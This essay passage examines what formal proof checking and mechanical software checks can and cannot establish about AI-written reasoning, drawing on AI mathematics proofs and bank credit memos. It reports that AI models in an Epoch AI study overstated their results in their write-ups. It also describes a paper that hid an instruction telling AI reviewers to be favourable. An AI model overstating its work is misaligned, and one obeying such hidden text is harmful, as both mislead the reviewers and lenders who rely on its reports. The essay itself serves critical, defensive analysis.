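Lean code may also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but the Lean check is not evidence that the written proof is sound. They also prove that no computer program can translate every ambiguous mathematical text faithfully. That result concerns the worst cases, so it is no reason to doubt an expert's reading of nine clear lines.

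A reader who accepts a result because the proof checker Lean verified it may not understand why it is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes such results but calls doing so basically an appeal to authority. Verification alone may be enough for a bank that only needs to know whether a figure is right, but a loan officer who has to explain a rejection also needs to understand the reasons for it.

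### The Yang–Mills committee

Some questions about a proof remain even when a computer has checked it. On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a prize. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

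Five outside experts examined the proof. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they accept the proof but criticise the lack of proper credit for the earlier human work it relies on. A check in Lean could not have produced this objection, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the ideas.

In June, mathematicians issued the Leiden Declaration, which warned that AI companies were bypassing peer review and threatening proper attribution, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. In August, experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over ten earlier results, Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

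Crediting sources is partly a matter of fairness, but it also affects how well people can challenge an argument. Suppose a credit memo takes its forecast of 10 percent growth from the borrower's own sales presentation without citing the presentation. A loan officer who reads both may think that two independent sources agree.

### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI that would match a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Their write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the human method.

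Epoch AI knew how large a gain was possible because people had already achieved it. A reader with only the write-ups would not have known that most of the possible improvement was missing.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used judges with even more relevant knowledge. AI agents did all the engineering on two research questions that the judges had already studied in their own papers, which were not yet published. The judges rejected both of the agents' results.

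These authors had worked on the same questions, so they probably knew where a plausible approach would go wrong. They may also have judged a rival version of their own work harshly. Two studies are too few to estimate how often agents fail. Still, the reviewers in both tests had knowledge of the problem that did not come from the model, which most readers of AI-written reasoning lack. Loan officers gain some of the same advantage when they assess an application before reading the assistant's memo.

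### What a bank can check mechanically

Software can check parts of a credit or compliance argument about as reliably as Lean checks a proof, but each check leaves a question for a person to answer.

| Part of the argument | What software can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | $14 million of debt divided by $4 million of earnings is 3.5 | Whether these are the right figures to divide |
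| Citations | The source exists and contains the quoted figure | Whether the source is reliable and supports the claim |
| Rule conditions | 3.5 is below the limit of 4 | Whether the code expresses what the rule means |
| Completeness | The file contains every required document | Whether the memo omits something important |
| Recommendation | It does not contradict the memo's own findings | Whether the reasons fairly represent the borrower |

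Arithmetic is the easiest to automate, but a program can divide correctly and still use the wrong earnings figure. If $1 million of the $4 million in earnings came from selling a building, the company's regular earnings are only $3 million and the ratio is 4.7, which is above the limit.

Software can check citations at a scale no human team could match. One audit covered nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that about one in 277 of those from early 2026 cited a paper that did not exist. The auditors used AI to separate invented references from badly formatted ones, but hidden text could manipulate an AI checker. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, which also covers the audit, describes a published paper with a hidden instruction telling AI reviewers to be favourable. A borrower could hide a similar sentence in a loan file, though an ordinary program that searches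 the accounts for a figure would ignore it.

Rules that look mechanical can be hard to write as code. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 and generally have to add up a customer's cash deposits from the same day. If a program tests each deposit separately, it will miss a customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon. Each comparison with the limit is correct, but the program has tested the wrong rule. Even a program that adds up the deposits can't determine whether the customer split them to avoid a report. An investigator has to judge that from the customer's history and explanation.

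Ordinary readers miss about six in ten omissions in AI-written reasoning. Mechanical checks do little about omissions that nobody anticipated, but they can give reviewers more time to look for them. A bank that writes 20,000 memos a year can have an expert review its debt-limit code once, and again whenever the rule changes, instead of asking officers to repeat the division for every memo. A mistake in that code would affect all of them, so the code needs the same independent validation as any other model the bank relies on.
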